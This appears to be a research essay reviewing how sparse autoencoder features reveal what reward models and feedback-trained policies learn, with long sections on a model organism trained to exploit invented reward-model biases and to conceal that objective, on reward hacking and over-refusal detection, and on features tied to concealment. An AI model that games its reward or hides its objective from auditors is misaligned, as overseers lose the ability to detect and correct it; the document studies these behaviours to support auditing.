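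Reward models can also use information that isn't in a list of text features. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment and compared their accuracy on pairs they had and hadn't seen. On PRISM, the best predictor of accuracy was which of the 21 language models had written each response. Authorship isn't among the labels in Movva and colleagues' PRISM list, though features such as avoiding the phrase "As an AI" may partly reflect it.

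Reward models get some of their preferences from the pretrained models they are built on, not from the comparison data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They then had the models rank one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma model did, and ranked words about relationships lower. Training on about 77,000 pairs narrowed the gap early on but did not close it. Even a complete description of the preference data would therefore leave out part of what a reward model rewards.

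A first test would be to repeat the regression on new pairs, using the reward model's choices instead of the annotators'. If refusals have a large effect on the annotators' choices and none on the model's, the model did not learn that preference. *SEAL* (2024) describes a similar analysis, which regresses reward scores on labelled features before and after preference training. Comparing the two sets of coefficients helps distinguish preferences the model learned in training from those it already had.

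These coefficients would still be correlations, so the next test is to change the text. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite a response with one attribute changed, then rewrites the result to change that attribute back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels some of the side effects of rewriting. *RewardExplainer* requires that adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises that response's score, and that removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score. GPT-4o's explanations of individual pairs passed both tests only 35–38% of the time across three reward models. Some failures may be due to poor rewrites, but a plausible description of how two responses differ is not enough to explain a reward model's choice.

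Rewriting can show that a reward model responds to refusals, but not which internal features it uses. Movva and colleagues' features can't be ablated in a reward model because they are directions in a different model's embeddings. A researcher would have to train a second dictionary on the reward model's activations and find the features that track refusals across many pairs. Ablating these features together should then reduce the effect of refusals on the score more than ablating equally active random features does. The two Arena reward models would be good models to test, since they differ only in the labels of 1,000 pairs and the ablation should push their safety accuracy in opposite directions.

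## What features show inside models trained by feedback or reinforcement learning

A policy is harder to describe than a reward model because it has no score to divide among features. It returns next-token probabilities hundreds or thousands of times per response, and none of its activations has to represent how good the response is. A researcher who wants to know what a policy optimizes for must first choose a measurable proxy, and that choice largely determines what the features can show. Researchers have used the reward that a text received, the changes that training made to the model, the policy's actions, and a reward reconstructed from its behaviour.

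### Recovering known feedback from small models

Marks and colleagues looked for "learned feedback patterns", which are patterns in a model's activations that arise during feedback training and help the model perform well on that feedback. They trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Ten people had rated each word in a list from −4 to +4. To compute a text's reward, the researchers added up its words' average ratings, divided the sum by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and +10. Because they knew this formula, they could compare anything they recovered from the models with the true reward, word by word.

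The researchers trained autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most, then trained a probe, a small linear model, on the autoencoders' outputs. The probe's training examples came in groups of three, such as sentences calling a film great, okay or awful. The researchers measured how far the model's activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", and used these distances as the probe's targets, choosing a positive sign for "great" and a negative sign for "awful".

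The researchers compared the probe's predictions with the true ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. They also set to zero the features whose labels GPT-4 judged relevant to the training task.

| Model | Kendall's tau | Average reward before ablation | Average reward after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
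| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Even the best tau, 0.093, means the probe ordered only about 55% of word pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two values are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Marks and colleagues point out that the probes still got the sign right for 76–92% of words, and suggest that exact ratings were too fine-grained a target. The low tau values are hard to reconcile with that sign accuracy. A probe that gets most signs right will rank most positive words above most negative ones, which should give a much higher tau unless nearly all the words have the same sign.

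The weak correlations also cast doubt on the example of "precious", which people rated positive and the probe scored negative. The example came from GPT-Neo-125m, the model with the lowest tau, so the probe may have been wrong about what the model had learned.

Results were far better on an easier task. Marks and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train the same three models and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, once on the HH comparisons and once on comparisons that favour toxic responses. New probes classified activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy in every case. However, the researchers tested both sets of models on texts from the same source and swapped the positive and negative labels for the toxic models, which doesn't change how well a linear classifier can separate the two groups. Any model that represents the difference between toxic and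 harmless text would pass this test, including one that had never received feedback.

Running the same probe on each model before feedback training would settle this, but the paper's baseline is an untrained probe with random weights. The closest comparison is in an appendix, where GPT-4 labelled 50 features from a Pythia-70m model trained with another sentiment reward and 50 from the original model. It described 21 of the trained model's features and 13 of the original's as detecting opinions or reviews of films. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Marks and colleagues also doubt that a quarter of the original model's features really detect film opinions, since every text GPT-4 saw was a film review.

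The ablations come closest to showing which features the policy uses, because they measure the reward of text it writes. But the ablated features were two to five times as active on strongly positive text as the average feature. Without a comparison to ablating equally active random features, the 13% drop in reward for Pythia-160m is weak evidence that the ablated features encoded what the model learned in training.

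### Reasoning that earned a high reward

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla and colleagues also used past reward as their stand-in. They started with a public collection of attempts at reasoning problems, written during reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 3. They kept 1,000 good attempts, with rewards of at least 2, and 1,000 bad ones, with rewards of at most 0.5. They ran these texts through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's activations.

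The paper does not say that this Llama model generated the attempts or was trained on their rewards. The model's features may therefore show how a language model represents text that earned a reward, which may differ from what a policy learned from the reward.

Nagilla and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separate good attempts from bad. The score is near 1 when each example lies much closer to its own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. It was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and plotted the examples in two dimensions with a method that tends to sharpen clusters. They acknowledge that the increase comes from choosing features for their ability to separate the classes and then measuring that separation.

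They next tested whether anything simpler could separate the classes. Good attempts had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for bad ones. A closed reasoning block, meaning that the model had marked the end of its reasoning, appeared in 100% of good attempts and 83% of bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of good attempts and 69% of bad ones. The table gives the AUC of classifiers that used only the text or only these cues. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

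| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is mostly about whether the solution is complete. The controls show that the classes can be separated without judging any reasoning, but they support the claim about completeness less clearly. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. Removing the formatting cues barely affected the text classifier, so the classes also differ in vocabulary. The controls also don't test which of these differences the selected features respond to. A more direct test would check whether the features still separate good and bad attempts that are equally long and equally complete.

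The reward may also have been given partly for completeness. If it included points for a properly formatted answer, a feature that tracks completeness describes the reward correctly, but labeling that feature "good reasoning" would be wrong.

The last control used an existing autoencoder for the same model that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, without any reward. Its silhouette score was 0.01, or 0.02 with only its 50 most discriminating features. The score of 0.79 therefore depends on training an autoencoder on these particular 2,000 texts, and Nagilla and colleagues interpret it as overfitting. They mention one control they did not run, which would train an autoencoder on similar reasoning that was not selected by reward. If that autoencoder also separated the classes, the reward would have contributed nothing to the features. A simpler check would be to test the selected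 features on new attempts.

The problem extends beyond one small dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature. This strongly activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as text that activates the feature without containing reasoning. No feature passed every test.

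They also explain why sparsity might favour such cues. In their simplified model, the activations for a piece of reasoning are

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

where **v**₁ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and **g** is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over many directions. A sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks the value in every direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, **g** covers 100 directions and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The value in each of the other directions is typically about 0.1, so most fall below 0.2 and disappear. The features keep 64% of the cue's energy (its squared size) but only about 1% of the rest, although both started out equal. Real autoencoders are more complicated than this, but the example shows how one could find the word "wait" and miss the reasoning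 around it.

### Training a policy only through features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025), the stand-in is the change that training makes. Ferrao and colleagues froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter that raises or lowers features in one middle layer. At each token, the adapter reads the activations **x** and outputs an adjustment **v** to the feature strengths **f**:

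$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}'-\mathbf{f}), \qquad \mathbf{f}' = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{v})$$

The adapter in Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning only changes features, so no part of its intervention is left unexplained. Despite the method's name, the adapter learns from fixed preference pairs by making the chosen response more probable per token than the rejected one.

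To find out which kinds of features training used, Ferrao and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, a language model, to classify every feature from its existing label. It classified whether each feature concerned alignment, such as honesty, harm or refusals, and whether it concerned style, such as punctuation, lists or headings. They then cancelled the adapter's changes to each group and measured the preference loss. They also trained new adapters that could not change style features.

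| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

The adapters relied more on style than on alignment. Cancelling the style changes removed 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, while cancelling the alignment changes removed 1% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues call this style-hacking and argue that the policy learned to control style because the preference objective requires it.

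The larger model supports only part of that argument. Its new adapter achieved 96% of the original improvement without changing any feature in the style group, so those features were useful but not necessary. Some style features may have remained available, though, because DeepSeek missed about two-thirds of those that a human annotator identified when checking 300 of the larger model's labels. The annotator also agreed with only about half of the features DeepSeek put in the alignment group. Ferrao and colleagues show that style features would still have a larger average effect than alignment features if all the features wrongly included in the alignment group had no effect.

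The result also does not show that style mattered more than substance. The instructions to DeepSeek excluded factual knowledge, mathematics and most other topics from the alignment group, so features for a correct or relevant answer usually belong to neither group. In the larger model, cancelling the changes to both groups left 55% of the improvement. Some of that could come from substance, but the researchers did not examine it.

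The trained policies were poor. On AlpacaEval, a test of general responses, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. In sample answers, the smaller model often left out the spaces between words. The loss could still fall because it depends only on the probabilities of responses that the model did not write. Ordinary training on the same objective reached a similar loss in the larger model while preserving its accuracy on mathematics, so the adapter and ordinary training probably changed the model in different ways. The study gives good evidence of how this adapter lowered the loss, but much weaker evidence of what preference training does to a normal policy.

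### Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can also train a policy normally and compare its features with those of the original model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen models. They trained one copy of each model by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate worked solutions. Unlike developers who compare versions of large production models, they could use the same data for both.

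They used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Every feature has a separate decoder direction for each model, and the relative lengths of the two directions show where the feature matters:

$$\text{share of trained model} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{\text{trained}}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{d}_{\text{original}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{d}_{\text{trained}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it is almost absent from the original. Most features were near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning produced many above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few, which agrees with the small changes Du and colleagues found. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that crosscoders with the kind of sparsity penalty used here can make shared features look specific to one model. The same analysis was applied to both training methods,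 so the contrast between them is more trustworthy than the number of new features.

If reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features, a list of new ones will leave out much of what the model learned. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for features that became more active on questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original got wrong. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other that recurred across five tests of general knowledge, although the training was on mathematics. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14–46% of these questions, and increasing their activation in the original models corrected 12–56%.

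The selection of questions guarantees part of this effect, so the figures are weaker causal evidence than they appear. The trained model starts with every answer right and the original with every answer wrong, so a disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another option will be right a third of the time, and half of the ten reported gains are no larger than that. Shi and colleagues do not report a comparison with random features. Even with that control, the features would explain only why the policy became more capable, which can happen without any change in its goals.

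### Actions in a simple game

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) studies a policy whose task is simple enough for a researcher to know what the policy should do. In the paper's version of the Game of Hidden Rules, the player sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two possible hidden rules assigns a bucket to each shape, and the game accepts or rejects each move.

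| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The best strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects it. A small transformer learned to do this, first by imitating successful moves and then by reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues froze it and trained an autoencoder on its activations at the tokens where it chooses a move. They added a term to the usual loss:

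$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 + \beta\|\mathbf{z}\|_1 + 0.1\,\|G(\mathbf{z})-\boldsymbol{\ell}\|_2^2$$

Here **h** is the activations, **z** is the feature strengths, **ℓ** is the policy's scores for the possible actions, and *G* is a linear layer that predicts those scores from the features. The extra term makes the autoencoder less likely to discard information that matters for choosing a move.

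For each shape and each bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features that predicted it correctly at least 80% of the time when active. At least one of the selected features was active on 79% of the moves with a given shape, and on all the moves to a given bucket. The bucket result is less impressive than it sounds, because when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. If the agent uses all four buckets equally, each group is active on about half of all moves, twice as often as the agent chooses its bucket. Some features may also have passed the 80% threshold by chance, since the dictionary has more than 8,000 features and one that is active only once or twice can easily be right every time. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how much of the coverage is due to chance. The extra loss term also trained the features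 to predict actions, so their success is partly a result of that training.

Some individual features have a clear description. One is active when the agent starts an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another is active when it correctly sends a square to bucket 2. Tan and colleagues describe these as parts of a strategy of testing a rule and switching. They could equally be features for particular moves, because the two rules send every shape to different buckets, so each combination of shape and bucket fits only one rule. If both rules sent circles to the same bucket, a researcher could check whether a feature distinguishes the rules while the agent makes the same move.

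These features describe the agent's situation and its choice of move, and none of them represents its goal. The method was very unlikely to find a goal feature, because the goal of clearing the board with few rejected moves is the same in every episode, and an autoencoder can store anything constant in its bias term instead of a feature. The same applies to a language model that pursues one aim in every conversation. A feature for the aim is likely to appear only if the data include cases where the aim is absent, such as activations from the model before training.

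Tan and colleagues also did not test whether the agent uses the features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the standard check for robot policies, which is to hold a feature at a high value while the policy runs. In the sorting game, a researcher could raise the feature for squares and bucket 2 under rule 2 and see whether the agent makes the wrong move.

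### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

The formula for the ideal policy suggests a way to get a score back. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

If β is 1 and training made one response ten times more probable but left another's probability unchanged, the first response's reward was about 2.3 points higher than the second's. This calculation holds only if training reached the ideal policy. It also depends on the probabilities of whole responses, so it doesn't provide a total that the contributions of individual features could sum to.

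In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score responses. The network receives one response from the trained policy and four from the model before training, and learns to score the trained policy's response highest. The researchers then applied an autoencoder to the network's last layer, because the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. They tested the network on policies trained with five known reward models, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81–0.89 with the true ones. New policies trained on the network's scores won 46–49% of comparisons with the original policies, as judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean no preference.

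This method comes closest of any in this section to describing what the policy was trained to do. However, its features belong to the new network, and it does not examine the policy's activations. Two policies that behave alike for different reasons would therefore get the same description, even if they would behave differently on other prompts.

Beigi and colleagues used the features to find reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. In a policy that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, with labels such as needless caveats and restating the same point. The features' combined contribution identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length. In a policy that refused too often, the AUC was 0.86 for the features and 0.63 for a simple rule.

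The features were therefore useful, particularly where no simple rule worked well. But Beigi and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking to choose the features, so someone had to recognise each kind beforehand. They acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacking nobody has anticipated, which is the harder problem researchers study with planted objectives.

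## A model trained to please reward models

When features suggest that a policy's objective is to produce solutions that look complete, researchers usually have no independent record of the objective to check this against. They can create one by training a model to have an objective they chose.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) shows how much it can matter to test a method on models whose aims are known. The researchers wanted to measure whether a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To test their method, they trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on documents claiming that one party preferred a certain coding style. The copies adopted the style to about the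 same degree whichever party the documents named, because they inferred that the party they had been trained to please would want it too. If the models' aims had been unknown, the researchers could easily have mistaken this for a wish to please the grader. When they rewrote the documents to give two parties opposite preferences, the method identified the right party in most tests.

Sparse features can be tested on a public model of this kind. In a 2025 auditing game, four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) described a new version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. This version was trained for reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes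 reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They released the model and its training data, so anyone can compare its features with what it learned.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama on documents that attribute 52 invented biases to reward models and cite a fictional University of Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The model learned from the documents as ordinary text, not from conversations.

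The second stage trained the model to act on the biases. The researchers sampled six responses to each of many chat prompts, four with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score without saying so and two without that instruction. A language model counted how many biases each response applied where it had a clear opportunity to do so. The researchers then paired the two responses that had the highest counts with the two that had the lowest, and used direct preference optimization to make the high-count responses more probable. This stage did not use a reward model. The original auditing game used imitation and reinforcement learning here, which are harder to reproduce with open tools.

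The third stage trained the model to hide its objective. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behaviour, so denying such effects serves the objective of scoring highly. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote conversations meant to get the trained model to reveal its objective. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers, one concealing the objective and the other revealing it.

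Each stage trained a new adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the earlier adapters fixed, so other researchers can examine the model as it was after each stage.

### Separate habits or one objective

The model might have learned dozens of separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and recommending films at the end of unrelated answers. To test whether it had learned something more general, Sheshadri and colleagues held out five biases, removing every second-stage example that applied one of them or could have. They wrote 100 prompts for each of these five and for each of five biases chosen from the 46 trained ones. The second stage made the model exploit both the held-out and the trained biases more often, and the third stage did not reverse this.

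The rise in the held-out biases is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of habits. However, the first stage of training included descriptions of all five, so the test shows only that the model acts on biases described in training, not that it would look for new ones.

The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained a copy to imitate the high-count responses, it exploited the trained biases more than it had after the first stage, but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some responses in which a held-out bias was relevant but absent, and that the copy learned to leave those biases out. Preference pairs avoid this problem because a bias that is absent from both responses does not affect the comparison.

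A harder test introduced new biases in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which said that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points, and then answered a question about another article. If the model pursued high scores in general, it should adopt the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, a mathematician. The replicated model adopted it only slightly more often for reward models, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. In the original model, based on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

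An independent researcher who later studied the replicated model ran a similar test on 2,250 responses. The prompts attributed five new preferences to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers, and the responses matched them 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. The scoring was crude, since any response with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points. The test also didn't include prompts without a stated preference, so most of the matches may have occurred anyway. If the detectors for four of the preferences almost always found a match and the fifth almost never did, the rate would be about 80% for any evaluator.

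The replicated model therefore clearly applies biases it has read about, but there is little evidence that it pursues reward-model scores in general. A researcher would need to show that the model has this general objective before calling a feature a representation of it.

### Why conversation did not reveal it

Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude question the model in 100 conversations after each stage, and recorded how often the model mentioned reward-model biases. It often mentioned them after the first two stages but almost never after the third, even when Claude knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

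They also tried two indirect methods from the original game. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a sentence about why an assistant is behaving strangely. In the original game, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second revealed information about the biases. In the replicated model, both rates fell to nearly zero after the third stage, with 100 samples per method. If the first method's true rate were still 1.2%, there would be about a 30% chance that none of its 100 samples revealed anything, so only the sentence-completion result clearly differs from the original.

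The earlier confessions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they may seem. In one example, a user asks about the model's habit of giving probabilities as odds. The model attributes the habit to a bias in reward models, cites the Oxford study and describes the habit as common among AI models. The researchers take this as knowledge of its objective, but the model could also be repeating the documents. It already confessed after the first stage, before anyone had trained it to exploit the biases.

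Its later denials are also hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to this model and to the ordinary Llama, and concluded that both are unreliable at describing themselves. A false answer may therefore reflect a lack of self-knowledge as well as training to conceal.

Further training can make the model report some of its biases. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of other models with known behaviours to train an adapter to make a model describe its own. With this adapter, the replicated model reported 16 of the 52 biases in response to 100 general questions, compared with two without it. It never said that it was optimizing for reward-model scores. The adapter may have missed this objective because each of its training examples described a single behaviour, or the model may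 have had no unified objective to report.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter that reviews a response after the model has written it. Some reviews explained that the model had included a detail because its reward model favours it, and many named the Oxford study. These explanations link the behaviour to reward models more directly, though they too could come from the documents the model had read.

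### Finding feature 30277

After failing to uncover the objective through conversation, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's features. They used an existing sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama's activations. In the original auditing game, by contrast, the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the biases.

They first measured features at the assistant token, which marks the start of the model's turn. The model has not yet begun its answer there, so an active feature might reflect how it is about to respond. They added up each feature's strength at this token across all the second-stage prompts and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. But the ranking did not compare the trained model with the ordinary one, so features that are strong in every conversation would also rank highly.

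One of the 20, feature 30277, stood out when the researchers looked at where else it was active. In conversations, it was active on the words with which the model:

- added a country's population in parentheses
- wrote numbers with needless decimal places
- recommended films
- encouraged the user to vote
- answered questions about differences with compare-and-contrast lists

These passages share little in subject or wording. The feature was also active on the first-stage documents, both where they described the biases and where they mentioned the Oxford study. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a common mechanism behind the behaviours and connected it to the idea of exploiting reward models.

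It would be surprising if an unrelated feature matched so many of the examples. But the researchers don't report how often the feature is active on biased text compared with ordinary text. They also did not ablate or steer it, so their evidence shows only that it accompanies the behaviour, which is not enough to call it a "mechanism".

It would also help to know whether the feature is active when the ordinary Llama reads the same conversations. In a baseline test by Dietz and colleagues, the ordinary model reviewed responses from the replicated model without being told about the biases. It flagged 46.1% of the responses that contained a bias and 1.7% of those that did not. Many biased responses are evidently odd enough for the ordinary model to flag, so a feature for out-of-place additions could be active on them even if it had no connection to reward models.

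### An old label on a new model

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the ordinary Llama on the large collection of chats used to train the dictionary, to see what feature 30277 originally meant. The feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. It was also active on discussions of machine learning and AI. The researchers suggest this may explain how it became associated with reward-model biases.

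An auditor who relied on a label written from those texts would probably read something about chemistry or technical language. That label could be accurate for the ordinary model and still be useless for the trained one. Suppose training adds a vector **δ** to the activations whenever the model applies a bias. If feature *i* is already active and the encoder uses the direction **w**_i to measure it, its strength changes by

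$$\Delta h_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

If **w**_i has length 1, **δ** has length 5 and the cosine similarity between them is 0.3, the feature becomes stronger by 1.5, but its direction accounts for only 9% of the squared length of **δ**. The old dictionary has no feature made for the new behaviour, so the behaviour appears as a change in whichever old features point partly the same way, and their labels describe what those directions were used for before.

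Training may also change features that have little to do with its purpose. Chopra measured how feature strengths drift during fine-tuning and found that some of the affected features had no apparent connection to the task. Chopra retrained all the weights of a much smaller model, so the changes in the replicated model may be smaller or larger.

Old labels are still convenient, and auditors use them. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, gives investigator agents a tool that applies the Goodfire dictionary and its existing labels to newly trained versions of Llama. The tool keeps the 50 strongest features at each token and discards those that concern only syntax. It also discards tokens whose features don't form a coherent group. This last step may make it harder to find a feature labelled "chemistry" that is active in the middle of a film recommendation, although the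 feature would be interesting because of that mismatch.

It is safer to write new labels from texts that activate the feature in the trained model, and to show the old labels beside them. Sheshadri and colleagues effectively did this for feature 30277 by reading the trained model's conversations. They therefore argue that a dictionary can help an audit even if it was not trained on the model being audited. Their example supports the claim that such a dictionary can help group behaviours, but the explanation of what those behaviours have in common came from the new texts.

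The researchers also had an advantage over an auditor because they knew all 52 biases. They did not run an auditing game and are "unsure whether discovering this feature would have helped" a team uncover the objective. An auditor with only the conversations might notice that the feature marks odd additions, which would be a useful lead. The link to reward models is clearest in the training documents, and an auditor who had those documents could find the link by reading them.

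### Features that separate hiding from confessing

The independent researcher who tested the model's response to different evaluators also looked for features associated with concealment. The third stage's training data contains 3,573 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher ran the answers through the model, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and encoded the averages with the Goodfire dictionary, which has 65,536 features. Forty-three features separated the two kinds of answer at a significance threshold of 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008, which corrects for the number of features.

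The researcher describes these features as more active in concealing answers, but the published code counts differences in either direction. One of the five printed examples also does not meet the threshold. These errors affect the count more than the main finding, because several differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Three controls help to interpret the features. First, the features associated with concealment did not distinguish the second stage's high-count responses from its low-count ones, so they probably do not mark the exploitation of biases. Second, the differences disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of answers alone, which is unsurprising because both answers in a pair follow the same conversation. Third, the ordinary Llama showed some of the same differences when run on the same answers.

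A second analysis compared four features after each stage of training. The table combines its results with those for the ordinary Llama. Each number is the feature's average strength in concealing answers minus its average strength in confessing ones.

| Feature | Ordinary Llama | After the documents | After training to exploit | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725: stock self-description, such as "As an AI language model" | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
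| 53054: praise for the question, then deflection | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 33404: no description given | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634: no description given | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The researcher concludes that the deflection features, 6725 and 53054, appear only after training to conceal. That fits feature 6725, which had almost no effect before then. But feature 53054 already separated the answers in the ordinary Llama. It stopped doing so after the first two stages, and after training to conceal its effect returned at twice the original size. Training to conceal may partly have restored Llama's original polite way of avoiding questions.

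Feature 33404 is harder to explain, because its difference was largest after the first stage, before the model had been trained to conceal anything. The researcher suggests that it was an early, crude signal to hide something. Without a description of the texts that activate it, that explanation is no better supported than others. Feature 57634 missed the corrected threshold in the first analysis, so it is not one of the 43.

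All these measurements come from a model reading finished answers without the questions that prompted them. They show how it represents evasive text, which may differ from what happens inside it when it evades a question. The third stage also trained the model on these pairs, so the changes may be specific to them. A better test would record activations while the model answers new questions about its objective.

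Only the confessing answers discuss reward models and their biases, so a feature can separate them from the concealing answers by responding to that subject or to the stock phrases that replace it. The two deflection features seem to respond to style, because their descriptions would fit many answers from an ordinary assistant with nothing to hide.

### Objective, subject or style

Feature 30277 could plausibly represent the objective of pleasing reward models, the topic of reward-model bias, or a style of writing in which the model adds irrelevant details to its answers. These interpretations predict different results in tests on the trained model.

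| Test | If it represents the objective | If it represents the subject | If it represents a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a factual article about reward-model bias | Little activity | Strong activity | Little activity |
| The model recommends a film because the user asked for one | Little activity | Possibly some activity | Little activity, unless the recommendation is out of place |
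| The model reads another writer's text with irrelevant details added | Little activity | Little activity, unless they resemble known biases | Strong activity |
| Researchers ablate the feature while the model answers | It exploits fewer biases, including held-out ones | It exploits them as before, but may recall less about them | It adds fewer irrelevant details of any kind |

The feature's activity on the training documents suggests that it represents their subject. Its activity on mentions of the Oxford study is evidence against a purely stylistic reading, since naming a study is not an irrelevant addition in a document about that study. Its activity in conversations is consistent with all three readings. The concealment data allows another quick check. If the feature represents the subject, it should be more active in the confessions, which discuss reward models, than in the concealing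 answers.

The ablation would need the usual control with random features. It would also need a measure of general answer quality, because a damaged model might exploit fewer biases just by writing worse answers.

Steering the model from the end of the first stage would be even more informative, because it knew the biases then but had not been trained to exploit them. If strengthening feature 30277 made that model apply many different biases, including the held-out ones, the feature would do more than represent a subject. If it only made the model talk about reward models, the feature would just represent that subject. Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model trained to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Strengthening a few features in the original model raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after training. Strengthening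 random directions did not have the same effect.

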